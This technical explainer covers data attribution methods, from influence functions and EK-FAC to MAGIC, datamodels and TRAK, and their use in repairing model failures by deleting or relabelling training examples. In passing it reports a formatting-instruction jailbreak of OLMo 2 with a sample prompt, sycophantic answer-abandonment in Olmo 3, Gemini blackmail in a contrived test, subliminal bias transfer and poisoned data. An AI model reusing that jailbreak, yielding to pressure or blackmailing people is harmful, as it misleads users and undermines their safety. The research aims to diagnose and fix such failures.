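# Repairing model failures by removing or reweighting the training data behind them

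## What does it mean to repair a model through its training data?

Repairing a model through its training data means tracing a bad behaviour back to the examples that produced it and changing those examples to get a model without that behaviour. The tracing relies on training data attribution, a group of methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. This estimate is called the example's attribution score.

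One example is a failure in OLMo 2, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released along with its training data. The model refuses most harmful requests, but when Xiao and Aranguri (2026) added harmless formatting instructions to such requests in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, it gave harmful answers about 7 percent of the time. Goodfire's web article on the same experiments, also titled *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, includes a sample prompt that requests a message spreading false information about a competitor and adds "(no more than 50 words)". The model refuses the same request when the word limit is removed.

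A copy of the model saved just before its preference training refuses both versions, so something in that stage caused the behaviour. The likely source is the 378,341 examples that the stage used. The hope is that, if a few thousand of them are responsible, somebody could find and remove them, run the stage again and get the same model without the failure.

### What a training example is

Language models are trained in stages, and "training example" means something different in each. Olmo 3 is a convenient illustration because Ai2 published the data for every stage.

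In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text. Each training example is a document, such as a web page, an academic paper or a file of code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.87 billion documents and about 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage, three quarters of them from web pages. Hardly any of this text was meant to instruct a model.

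Mid-training keeps the same task but uses a much smaller and more carefully selected body of text, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3. An example might be a maths problem with a worked solution, a Reddit discussion that a model has rewritten as a multiple-choice question, or a "thinking trace", the step-by-step reasoning that another model produced before answering. The mix also contains instructions with answers, so Olmo 3 is trained on assistant-style text before anyone starts training it as an assistant. This makes it harder to attribute the assistant's behaviour to a later stage.

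Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to behave as an assistant by training it on prompts paired with finished answers, which it learns to reproduce. The 7-billion-parameter "Think" version of Olmo 3 trained on about 2.27 million of these examples. Some of the prompts come from real chat logs, and other language models, including DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, generated many of the answers.

Preference training comes next, usually by a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one accepted and one rejected, and training makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. For OLMo 2, Ai2 sampled answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The best-graded answer became the accepted one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri print a real pair in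 which a user asks for a medieval British insult for someone called Tobi. The accepted answer calls him "dumber than a turnip", and the rejected one is "I can't assist with that."

Olmo 3's last training stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training process rewards the good ones. An example in that stage has a prompt but no fixed answer, so there is less to score or edit.

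To repair a failure, developers need to know which training stage it came from, and they usually find out by comparing copies of the model saved between stages. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* for sycophantic agreement, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12 percent after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 32 percent after preference training. This pattern may not hold for other models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of the Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT combined, and warns against assuming the same of other model families.

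### Four ways to score an example

For each training example, gradient-based methods compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a training step on that example would move the model's parameters. They then compare it with the direction that would make the behaviour more likely. Influence functions are the best-known version, and EKFAC and LESS are two approximations that researchers use on language models.

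Activation-based methods use activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. Xiao and Aranguri subtract the average activations for a pair's rejected answer from those for its accepted answer. They also subtract the average activations for a harmless answer from those for a harmful one, and score the pair by how closely the two directions line up. A probe is a simple classifier or direction computed from activations in this way. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee train one probe per behaviour, using synthetic answers that strongly show the behaviour and others that show its opposite.

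An LLM judge is a language model that scores each example against a written rubric, for instance on a scale from −5 to 5. It doesn't need access to the internals of the model being repaired.

Statistical methods train many models on different subsets of the data and find which examples' presence correlates with the behaviour. One such method, datamodels, fits a linear predictor to the results of thousands of training runs. Few people could afford to train a large language model that many times.

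The other three are cheap enough to run over a whole dataset. Xiao and Aranguri put the cost of ranking all 378,341 OLMo 2 pairs at about $30 for their probe (not counting the work of building it), $320 for LESS and $500 for an LLM judge.

### The steps of a repair

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, divide the job into "cause identification" and "treatment". With language models it usually runs like this:

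1. Collect cases on which the model misbehaves. These form the failure set. Some failures of the same kind should stay out of the search, so that there is something left to test on; these are the held-out failures. Xiao and Aranguri built their probe from 150 machine-written prompts and tested the repair on 120 others from logs of real users.
2. Score every training example in the suspect stage against the failure set.
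3. Choose which examples to act on. Somebody has to pick a cut-off, and the choices vary a lot: Xiao and Aranguri tried the top 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs, while Rosser and Lee took the top 10 percent and then the top 25 percent. It is also possible to act on a whole source, such as every answer that one particular model wrote.
4. Change the data.
5. Retrain from the copy saved before the stage in question, or update the finished model directly.
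6. Check the result on the held-out failures and on unrelated abilities, and compare it with a model retrained after the same number of random deletions. Random deletion also shrinks the dataset, and a smaller dataset can weaken a behaviour all by itself.

Training minimises a weighted sum of losses, L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ), where θ is the model's parameters, zᵢ is one example, ℓ is the loss on that example and wᵢ is its weight, normally 1. Removal, also called filtering, sets the weights of the chosen examples to 0. Reweighting keeps the examples but raises or lowers their weights. Repeating a document has much the same effect as raising its weight, and developers routinely do this for reasons unrelated to repair. For example, one sampling schedule that Ettinger and colleagues show for web text discards the bottom 40 percent by quality and repeats the top 5 percent seven times.

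Label switching applies only to preference pairs. It swaps the accepted and rejected answers, so a pair that rewarded compliance now rewards refusal. Deleting the pair would only remove the reward for compliance.

Response replacement keeps the prompt and substitutes an answer written by another model. This makes sense when the failure comes from the model that wrote the original answers. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes two such failures in Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario, and attributes both largely to behaviour transferred from the "teacher" model used for SFT.

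Unlearning updates the trained model, rather than the dataset, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. If the update works, it avoids a full retraining run.

### Two aims

Tanno and colleagues compare a repair to medical treatment: it should cure a specific problem and leave the healthy parts as they were.

A repair must also prevent the failure in cases that haven't been collected. A version of OLMo 2 that no longer failed when given the instruction "no more than 50 words" but still failed when given "respond in formal English" would not count as repaired, because both instructions trigger the same failure.

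A repair should also leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone, which rules out fixing the OLMo 2 failure by simply skipping preference training. In Xiao and Aranguri's measurements, the copy saved before that stage almost never complies, but it scores 53.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, against 72.5 percent afterwards. It also wrongly refuses harmless prompts about twice as often (14.4 percent against 6.8 percent on XSTest). Ai2 describes similar results from other experiments by Goodfire, in which preference training improved Olmo's general capabilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions inside a fictional story. A developer wants to keep the first effect and remove the second, but the same dataset produced both.

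Retraining can work against this aim. Tanno and colleagues point out that a network retrained from scratch may differ drastically from the original because of random initialisation and noise in training. Restarting from a saved copy should reduce that problem but probably won't eliminate it.

Both aims also depend on the assumption, which Tanno and colleagues state explicitly, that the training data caused the failure. A model can fail for other reasons, such as poor optimisation, and then editing the examples may not help.

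### Resemblance and causation

Whether a training example resembles the failure is a different question from whether the failure would disappear if the example had never been there. People confuse the two partly because the answers sometimes agree. One of the pairs that Goodfire's probe ranked highest for the OLMo 2 failure contains a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, with compliance accepted and refusal rejected. Pairs like this one resemble the failure, at least in that both favor compliance over refusal. They may have taught the model to comply, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they did.

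The causal question has an exact form. Tanno and colleagues define the responsibility of a set of examples C as

r(C) = log p(F | D∖C) − log p(F | D)

Here D is the training data, D∖C is D without C, and F is the failure set with the correct answers filled in. The two terms measure how probable those answers are under a model trained without C and under one trained on all of D. If r(C) is large and positive, deleting C would have helped. The definition places no condition on what the examples in C look like.

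The definition also refers to a set of pairs, because deleting one pair out of 378,341 will almost certainly not fix the failure. If a hundred pairs all train the model toward the same behavior, each of them looks harmless when tested alone.

It is easy to find training data that resembles a model's behavior without causing it. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 on a small sample of its SFT data. One behavior they studied was the model's tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2 percent of the training documents contain such wording, and deleting the 10 percent that their methods ranked highest did not make the model say it less. They then tested bold type, which is very easy to identify in the data. Removing every bold marker from the training text did not reduce the share of answers containing bold.

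Training data can also cause a failure that reading the examples one at a time would not reveal. Blank and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 preference data for examples of the sycophantic agreement that the model learns from it. The behaviour requires a conversation of more than one turn, and only 4 percent of the examples have one. A pattern search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and in none of them does the assistant abandon a correct answer under pressure. The data still caused the behaviour. Half of the dataset consists almost entirely of pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the accepted answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. Training on those pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, compared with 0.6 percent when the accepted and rejected answers were swapped.

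Attribution methods measure different things. Activation-based scores measure a kind of similarity inside the network. An LLM judge measures similarity in the text, unless its instructions ask for something else. Rosser and Lee told theirs to ignore a document's topic and look for patterns that could reinforce the behaviour indirectly, which amounts to asking it to guess at causes. Gradient-based methods estimate how the model would change if examples were removed from training, sometimes badly. Datamodels come closest to measuring that effect, because they involve training models without the examples.

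Researchers usually test whether data caused a behaviour by changing the data and checking whether the behaviour changes. The test works for abilities as well as failures. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) used attribution to study social reasoning in Olmo 3. Ai2 reports that when the model unlearned the most influential documents in the literature category of its training data, its score on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, dropped further than when it unlearned random documents from that category. Because both sets came from the same category, a broad similarity of subject cannot explain the difference.

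## How does an attribution score decide which data to remove?

Deleting each preference pair behind the OLMo 2 failure in turn, and retraining each time, would take 378,341 training runs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) call this approach computationally prohibitive in *DATE-LM*, their benchmark of attribution methods for language models, and point out that even approximate versions need hundreds of runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect of each deletion from one trained model.

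### The influence function

Take a model trained on n examples, with parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ). Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. Training then minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ)

and the best parameters shift slightly. At the new minimum the gradient of this whole expression must be zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the rate at which the parameters move:

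dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. H describes how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from θ̂ in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the parameter change larger in directions where the loss rises more slowly. The minus sign is there because extra weight on z moves the parameters towards a lower loss on z.

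Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε = −1/n, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note. The two minus signs cancel, and the parameters move by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z). The last step is to see what this does to the failure set. Write L(F) for the loss on the failure set with the correct answers filled in, and ∇L(F) for its gradient. Then deleting z changes that loss by about

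(1/n) ∇L(F)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ᵀ turns the first gradient into a row, so that the product is a single number. If the number is negative, deleting z should reduce the failure, and z is a candidate for removal. If it is positive, z was helping.

Researchers use different sign conventions, and somebody who mixed them up would delete the data that made the failure less likely. Tanno and colleagues flip the sign so that harmful examples have positive scores. Grosse and colleagues measure the log-probability of an answer the model gave, so a positive score marks text that made that answer more likely. If the answer was the failure, the examples to remove are those with positive scores.

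Tanno and colleagues also get the same score in the other direction, by training the model on the corrected failure cases and checking which training examples it then predicts worse, since those examples conflict with the correction.

The product ∇L(F)ᵀ H⁻¹ is the same for every training example, so computing it once, before scoring the examples, saves most of the work. Each example then requires only one gradient and one dot product.

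### Eight labels and one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the number it predicts, and fits it to eight labels by minimizing squared error. Six labels are 1 and two are 9. The best fit is the average, so the model learns 3.

If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for a label y is 3 − y. For a 9 that is −6, so deleting one 9 should move the prediction by −6/8, or −0.75. Deleting both should move it twice as far. Retraining gives different answers:

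| Deleted | Formula predicts | Retraining gives |
|---|---|---|
| One label of 1 | 3.25 | 3.29 |
| One label of 9 | 2.25 | 2.14 |
| Both labels of 9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The formula always divides by eight, but after one 9 is deleted, only seven labels remain and each of them, including the other 9, counts for more. Deleting the first 9 lowers the prediction by 0.86, and deleting the second lowers it by another 1.14. Scores can be summed because each is a slope measured at the same point, the model trained on everything. But each deletion changes the model that the next one acts on, so the real effect of deleting several examples isn't the sum of their individual effects.

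The error can be larger for the loss than for the prediction. Say the failure set contains one case, whose correct answer is 1. The loss on it starts at 2, and the formula gives each 9 a score of −1.5. Deleting both should therefore bring the loss down to −1, which is impossible for a squared error. (The real loss falls to 0.)

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) calculate the size of this error for linear regression in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. When one example is deleted, the formula's estimate is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how strongly the fit depends on that data point. In the eight-label model h is 1/8, so the correction changes 0.75 to 0.86. If there are c identical copies of an example, deleting them all has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one. This ratio is 2.33 for the two 9s, but it has no upper limit. With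 ten copies and a leverage of 0.09, it is 91.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) studies a more accurate formula that recomputes H from only the examples that would remain. It is exact for squared error and gives 1.0 for the two 9s. But it needs a new matrix inverse for every group tested, which makes it impractical for finding which group to remove.

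### Two identical neighbours

In the eight-label example, the scores are wrong but the ranking is still right. The two 9s have the worst scores, and they are the right labels to delete. In other cases, redundancy can make the ranking wrong too.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. Suppose it labels a photo of a dog "cat" because the two closest training photos are identical and somebody labelled both "cat" by mistake. The next closest photo is correctly labelled "dog". Deleting one of the mislabelled photos doesn't change the answer, because the other still determines it, but deleting both corrects the error.

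Removing either mislabelled photo alone has exactly zero effect, the same as removing an unrelated photo of a bicycle, so scores for single examples give no basis for ranking either near the top. Better estimates wouldn't help, because zero is the correct effect of removing one photo, but a repair depends on the effect of removing both. Koh and colleagues raise the same concern about clusters of training points in general.

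Ranking examples by their individual effects can select two that have less effect when deleted together than the stronger one has when deleted alone. Hu and colleagues construct regressions in which this happens with the two highest-ranked examples, and they call it cancellation.

### How well the sums predict group effects

Koh and colleagues measured how large the errors are on real data, using logistic regression on five datasets, including spam emails, hospital readmissions and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they made 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training examples. They filled most groups with similar examples to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible. They then retrained the model without each group and compared the result with the group's summed scores.

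The summed scores often got the size of the effect wrong, usually by making it too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99. Some of that agreement is probably because group sizes varied a hundredfold, and bigger groups tend to have bigger predicted and actual effects. Koh and colleagues also found that the agreement isn't guaranteed, since they could build groups from synthetic data for which the summed scores pointed in the opposite direction from the more accurate formula.

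*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second term to the formula to account for interactions between pairs of examples in the group. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, this improved the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining. The improvement was at least 15 percent for groups from a single class, and more than 40 percent for almost all random groups containing over 36 percent of the data. Both versions did much worse on a small neural network trained on the same digits, where they underestimated the effects and had no significant correlation with retraining.

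Ordering groups well is also different from finding the worst one. Koh and colleagues supplied the groups and tested how well the scores ordered them, but a repair requires finding the group first, which means looking at the extremes of the ranking. Hu and colleagues show that scores can correlate well with the true effects overall and still be misleading at those extremes, because the formula most underestimates the effects of high-leverage examples.

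### Searching for a group

Checking every possible group is infeasible, since the number of ways to choose 3,000 pairs out of 378,341 has more than 7,500 digits. But if the effect of a group is the sum of its members' scores, the best group of size K to remove is the K examples with the worst scores. Tanno and colleagues make this approximation explicitly, to replace the search over subsets with a single pass through the data.

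A more careful method is to delete the worst example, retrain, score the remaining examples again and repeat. Hu and colleagues compared this adaptive method with the one-pass ranking on a regression predicting concrete strength, a waveform classification task and a small neural network for handwritten digits. The adaptive method found more influential groups in all three, at every group size they tried. It handles cancellation well because, after the first deletion, the second example's new score shows that removing it would do harm.

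But it can't undo a bad first choice. If the responsible examples form a cluster that looks unimportant one at a time, the method removes other examples first and may never reach the cluster. It would fail on the two mislabelled photos, which both score zero in the first round. It also takes a lot of compute, since deleting 3,000 pairs this way would require 3,000 rounds of retraining or of some faster substitute.

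Basu and colleagues search for the whole group at once. With their pairwise term, choosing K examples becomes a quadratic optimisation problem, which they solve approximately by letting each example be partly in the group. On synthetic data, this found groups with a larger estimated influence than the ranking did, especially for large groups. However, they measured influence with their own formula, so the result shows that the optimiser works but is weaker evidence of what retraining would do.

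Deciding on the groups beforehand takes less computation. Koh and colleagues did this for MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, treating each crowdworker's contributions as one group. The groups' summed scores had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effects of retraining without them. Grouping by source or by near-duplicates keeps redundant examples together, so that removing a group leaves no copies behind. This only works if someone correctly guesses which examples belong together before seeing any results.

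### What large models approximate

So far H has been a matrix that a computer could invert. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries. It may not even have an inverse, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and many directions in the parameter space are almost flat.

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It involves several replacements:

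- Instead of the Hessian they use the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters. They also add a small constant to its diagonal, called damping, so that an inverse always exists.
- They treat the layers of the network as independent of each other, which splits the matrix into one block per layer.
- They build each block from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and one describing the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with about 34 million. EK-FAC then corrects the scale of the result along each of the directions that the two matrices define, which takes another 17 million numbers.
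- They only count influence that passes through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treat the attention layers as fixed.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), a follow-up, reports that leaving out the attention layers lowers EK-FAC's accuracy from 0.612 to 0.523 on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters. It still recommends leaving them out for large models, to save computation.

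The gradients also take a lot of compute. Computing one for every document in a pretraining corpus would take about as much as pretraining the model, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus. In some experiments they kept the 10,000 sequences that overlapped most with the query in distinctive words. They warn that this can hide the most interesting cases, in which text influences the model without sharing the query's wording. Fine-tuning and preference datasets are small enough to score in full.

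A more basic problem, which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, is that influence functions for neural networks match retraining poorly. The functions approximate the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, with a penalty for moving away from its current parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues tested how well EK-FAC estimates that effect, but they didn't test whether the effect predicts the result of retraining without the data, which anyone planning a removal needs to know.

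### Computing the slope exactly

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids most of these approximations. Training is a long series of small updates, and each update depends on the weights of the examples in its batch. MAGIC works backward from the last update to the first, using the chain rule to add up how much each example's weight affected the final loss. It doesn't need H or assume that training reached a minimum.

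To test their method, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted a random 1 percent of the training data, retrained, and repeated this with many different random subsets. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97. EK-FAC and TRAK, another popular method, did no better than guessing. The comparison puts these older methods at a disadvantage, because they try to predict the average over many training runs, while Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and data order and predict the behaviour of one particular model. Still, the gap suggests that a lot of the error in ordinary influence scores comes from estimating the slope badly.

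For each quantity to be explained, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A repair might need only one quantity, such as the average loss over the failure set. The method also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights has a small and regular effect, and many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest starting the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but then the data from those first steps get no score.

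Even an exact slope gives only a linear estimate of what happens when data is removed. For the eight labels, MAGIC would predict 2.25 and 1.5, the same as the ordinary formula, because the error there didn't come from the matrix. Ilyas and Engstrom see the same limit in their experiments, where the predictions are almost perfect when they delete 1 percent of the data but worse when they delete 20 percent.

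Their deletions were also random. The top-ranked examples are probably much more alike than randomly chosen ones, so they may interact more strongly. Hu and colleagues also criticise this kind of test because it assumes that effects add up, so a method might do well on it partly because it makes the same assumption.

### Where to cut the list

The simplest rule is to delete every example with a harmful score, and Tanno and colleagues write their algorithm this way. It works perfectly on the eight labels, where only the 9s have harmful scores. But in a large dataset most examples have little to do with the failure, and if their scores are mostly noise, about half of them will have harmful scores by chance. Deleting everything with a harmful score also gives the largest predicted improvement, but that prediction is unreliable because the formula only works well for small changes to the data,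 and this change is huge.

Another option is to delete examples until their scores add up to the desired improvement. With the eight labels, lowering the prediction from 3 to 1 would seem to require deleting three 9s, by their scores of 0.75 each, but deleting the only two 9s is enough. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the sums were also usually smaller than the actual effect, so this rule would often delete more than necessary. It can't be used with probe scores or an LLM judge's ratings, which rank examples without predicting a change in loss.

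Most people remove a fixed number of examples, the K with the highest scores. The scores don't help much in choosing K. Grosse and colleagues found a few sequences with very high influence and a long tail of weaker ones, with the total influence spread over many sequences, so there was no obvious cutoff. Which examples are removed may matter more than how many. If the cutoff splits a cluster of near-duplicates, the copies left in the training data can still produce the same behaviour, like the second mislabelled photo.

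When people use the scores to choose which data to keep, similarity among the top-scoring examples causes a different problem. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), small networks trained on the 500 to 5,000 highest-scoring images did worse than networks trained on random images, because the selection left out entire classes. To select a more varied set of pretraining data, Jiao and colleagues use Gumbel-top-k, which adds random noise to the scores before ranking. To find unsafe examples to filter out, they take the K highest-scoring examples without adding noise.

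The top K can also contain examples that a developer would want to keep. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested whether each method could find them. The attribution methods did substantially worse when the harmless data included safe refusals of toxic requests, because they had trouble distinguishing the refusals from the unsafe answers. Deleting the refusals could make a safety failure worse.

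The remaining approach is to try several cut-offs and retrain for each, as Xiao and Aranguri did for OLMo 2. The same scores can be used for every cut-off, but each extra cut-off requires another training run, and the best one must be tested on failures that weren't used to choose it.

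## What did the first experiments on image classifiers show?

Researchers tried removing training data from image classifiers before they tried it on language models. A small classifier can take seconds to retrain, and an experimenter can plant a fault in its training data and then check whether a method finds it. In 2019, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara improved two classifiers by deleting influential examples, which they found by retracing the steps of training (*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*). One classifier recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other recognised small photographs from CIFAR-10 of things such as cats, dogs and planes. In 2022, Tanno and colleagues used the same two datasets to repair specific failures.

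### Training on the failures to find their causes

To find the suspects, they train the finished model a little further on the corrected failure cases and look for training examples that become less likely. The score of a training example z is

r(z) = log p(z | θ̂) − log p(z | θ′)

where p(z | θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to z's label, θ̂ is the original set of parameters and θ′ is the set after the extra training.

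Training on a few hundred failures and nothing else could easily damage the model. To limit this, Tanno and colleagues borrow elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a technique for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one. The extra training maximises

log p(F | θ) − (N/2) (θ − θ̂)ᵀ J (θ − θ̂)

Here F is the failure set with correct labels, N is the number of training examples, and J (the Fisher information) estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on each parameter. Parameters that strongly affect the old predictions can hardly change, while the others can change fairly freely.

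For example, the model with eight labels and one parameter predicts 3, and the failure set contains one case whose correct answer is 1. With J equal to 1, the extra training moves the prediction to 25/9 (about 2.78), the same prediction that training on all nine labels would give. The loss on each 9 rises from 18 to 19.36, and the loss on each 1 falls from 2 to 1.58. The 9s therefore get positive (harmful) scores and the 1s get negative scores.

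One step of this extra training would give the ordinary influence function. Tanno and colleagues instead train until the model converges, which should be more accurate, and they only need to do it once for the whole dataset. Their method scored CIFAR-10 in about 8 minutes on one GPU, compared with 17 and 22 minutes for two versions of the ordinary influence function and 2.3 hours for the method of Hara and colleagues.

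To test a repair, they divided the test images by whether the original model got them right. They used half of the misclassified images, the query set, to score the training images, and kept the other half as held-out failures. The correctly classified images formed the remaining set, on which accuracy starts at 100 percent, so any damage from the repair is easy to see. They then deleted the highest-scoring training images and continued training the model on the rest, without using the query images.

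### Flipped labels

In the first experiment, Tanno and colleagues randomly flipped training labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cat and dog. The model's mistakes were then mostly in those classes. The EWC scores ranked flipped labels higher than the other methods did, and deleting the top-ranked images raised accuracy on the held-out failures without lowering it on the remaining set. All the methods compared did better than random deletion.

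They also trained a reference model on everything except the flipped labels. This might seem to be the best that deletion could achieve, since it removes every planted fault and nothing else. But on MNIST, once a method had deleted about 1,000 images, it did better than the reference on the failures, and this was true of every method tested. So the failures must also have come from images whose labels nobody had flipped. (A thousand images was a lot, because the MNIST training set in these experiments had only 3,000.)

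The search didn't need many failures either. With a query set of about 20 images, all the methods still beat the reference on MNIST. The main drawback of using so few was lower accuracy on the remaining set.

### Ugly images that did little harm

In the second experiment, Tanno and colleagues left the labels alone and added random noise to 30 percent of the images in four classes of each dataset, about 12 percent of all the training data. Anyone cleaning the dataset by eye would delete these images first, because the noise turned pixels black or white in MNIST and blurred the CIFAR-10 photographs with random speckle.

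Deleting all the corrupted images and retraining barely reduced the failures. The EWC ranking contained few corrupted images among its top 1,000 for MNIST or its top 20,000 for CIFAR-10, yet deleting these top-ranked images repaired the failures better than any other method. Many of the highest-ranked images were ambiguous, such as badly written digits and close-up views of vehicles. One was a 3 labeled as a 5 in the original MNIST.

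Most of these images came from classes without any added noise. Tanno and colleagues suggest that the noise left the four affected classes with fewer usable images, so deleting images from the other classes restored the balance. If so, many of the deleted images were harmful only because their classes were overrepresented. Rebalancing may also explain part of the flipped-label result.

In a third experiment, Tanno and colleagues deliberately poisoned images in the same classes. They altered the images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases a model's error, and gave each one the label predicted by a separate model that the alteration had fooled. Deleting all the poisoned images helped the held-out failures far more than deleting all the randomly corrupted ones had. Most of the attribution methods found poisoned images more often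 than chance, and deleting their top-ranked images helped much more than deleting exactly the poisoned ones.

Language models can have the reverse problem, where harmful data look harmless. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a bias from another model's text, which has no visible connection to the bias. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that attribution methods worked inconsistently across models and biases, even though attribution should have an advantage here because it doesn't depend on what the text appears to be about. Deleting individual tokens worked much better than deleting whole examples.

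### Treating the model

For the second half of the repair, Tanno and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the suspect images without going through the rest of the data again. They reversed the extra training so that it lowered the probability of the suspect images' labels, and they kept the same penalty for changing important parameters.

Using the flipped-label data, they removed the top 15 percent of images this way and compared the result with a simpler, single-step update. On MNIST, the EWC update gave a much better trade-off between fixing failures and preserving correct answers, and it came close to continued training on the cleaned data. On CIFAR-10, its best accuracy on the failures was 5 percent higher than the simpler update's, but its best accuracy on the remaining set was less than 1 percent lower.

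Tanno and colleagues also tried training directly on the failures with their correct labels, which avoids the search for bad training data. This fixed more of the held-out failures than deletion did, but accuracy on the remaining set was 6 percent worse on MNIST and 21 percent worse on CIFAR-10 than with continued training on the cleaned data. Training on both the cleaned data and the failures gave the best trade-off. These preliminary results suggest that deletion's main advantage is that it does less damage to performance elsewhere.

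### Deleting images until a prediction flips

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Researchers trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, at about 17 seconds per network. For every test image, they recorded the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any wrong class. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the margin based on which training images were included, and used the coefficients as attribution scores.

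Training on random halves partly solves the problem of the two identical dog photos that somebody labelled "cat". Half of the random subsets that contain one photo lack the other, so the regression gives each photo half of the full effect, and the two scores add up to the right total. The method works less well for larger clusters. With ten copies, each one matters only when the other nine are absent, which happens in about one in 500 random halves. If the networks train on only 10 percent of the data, it happens almost 40 percent of the time. In simulations, Ilyas and colleagues also found that smaller subsets were better for detecting the effects of large groups, and larger subsets for those of small groups.

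To find out how many training images a prediction depended on, they deleted the 10 highest-scoring images and retrained, then did the same with 20, 40 and so on. From these results they estimated how many deletions would bring the margin to zero and added 20 percent to be safe. They then retrained several more models without that many of the highest-scoring images to check that the average margin was negative. They did this for 300 randomly chosen test images, and the average margin was negative for more than 90 percent of them.

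For about half of the test images, deleting 250 or fewer training images was enough (the paper's introduction gives the figure as under 200). For a fifth of them, fewer than 40 were enough. Even the best other attribution method needed over 600 deletions for the easiest fifth. All of these numbers are upper bounds, since the search could have missed a smaller set.

These results show that a prediction can depend on a tiny part of the training data. A repair may require changing more of the data, because it has to correct many failures at once, whereas each set of images was chosen to flip one prediction.

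Ilyas and colleagues also tried mislabelling training images instead of deleting them. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images was enough to make the model misclassify the test image. A wrong label pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while deletion only removes support for the right one. Switching labels also had a larger effect than deletion in the preference data for OLMo 2, where Xiao and Aranguri reduced harmful behaviour by 63 percent by deleting the suspect pairs and by 78 percent by switching their labels.

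The scores also predicted the size of the effects. Ilyas and colleagues deleted sets of 10 to 1,280 images, including the top-ranked ones, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the deleted images' scores. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite photographs. This test is more relevant to repair than deleting images at random.

### The same test with fewer models

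Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, greatly reduced the number of networks needed by treating each one as approximately linear in its parameters. They compressed the gradient of every example with a random projection, applied a standard formula for logistic regression, and averaged the scores over several networks. With 100 networks, the method was about as good at finding images that flip a prediction as datamodels built from 50,000.

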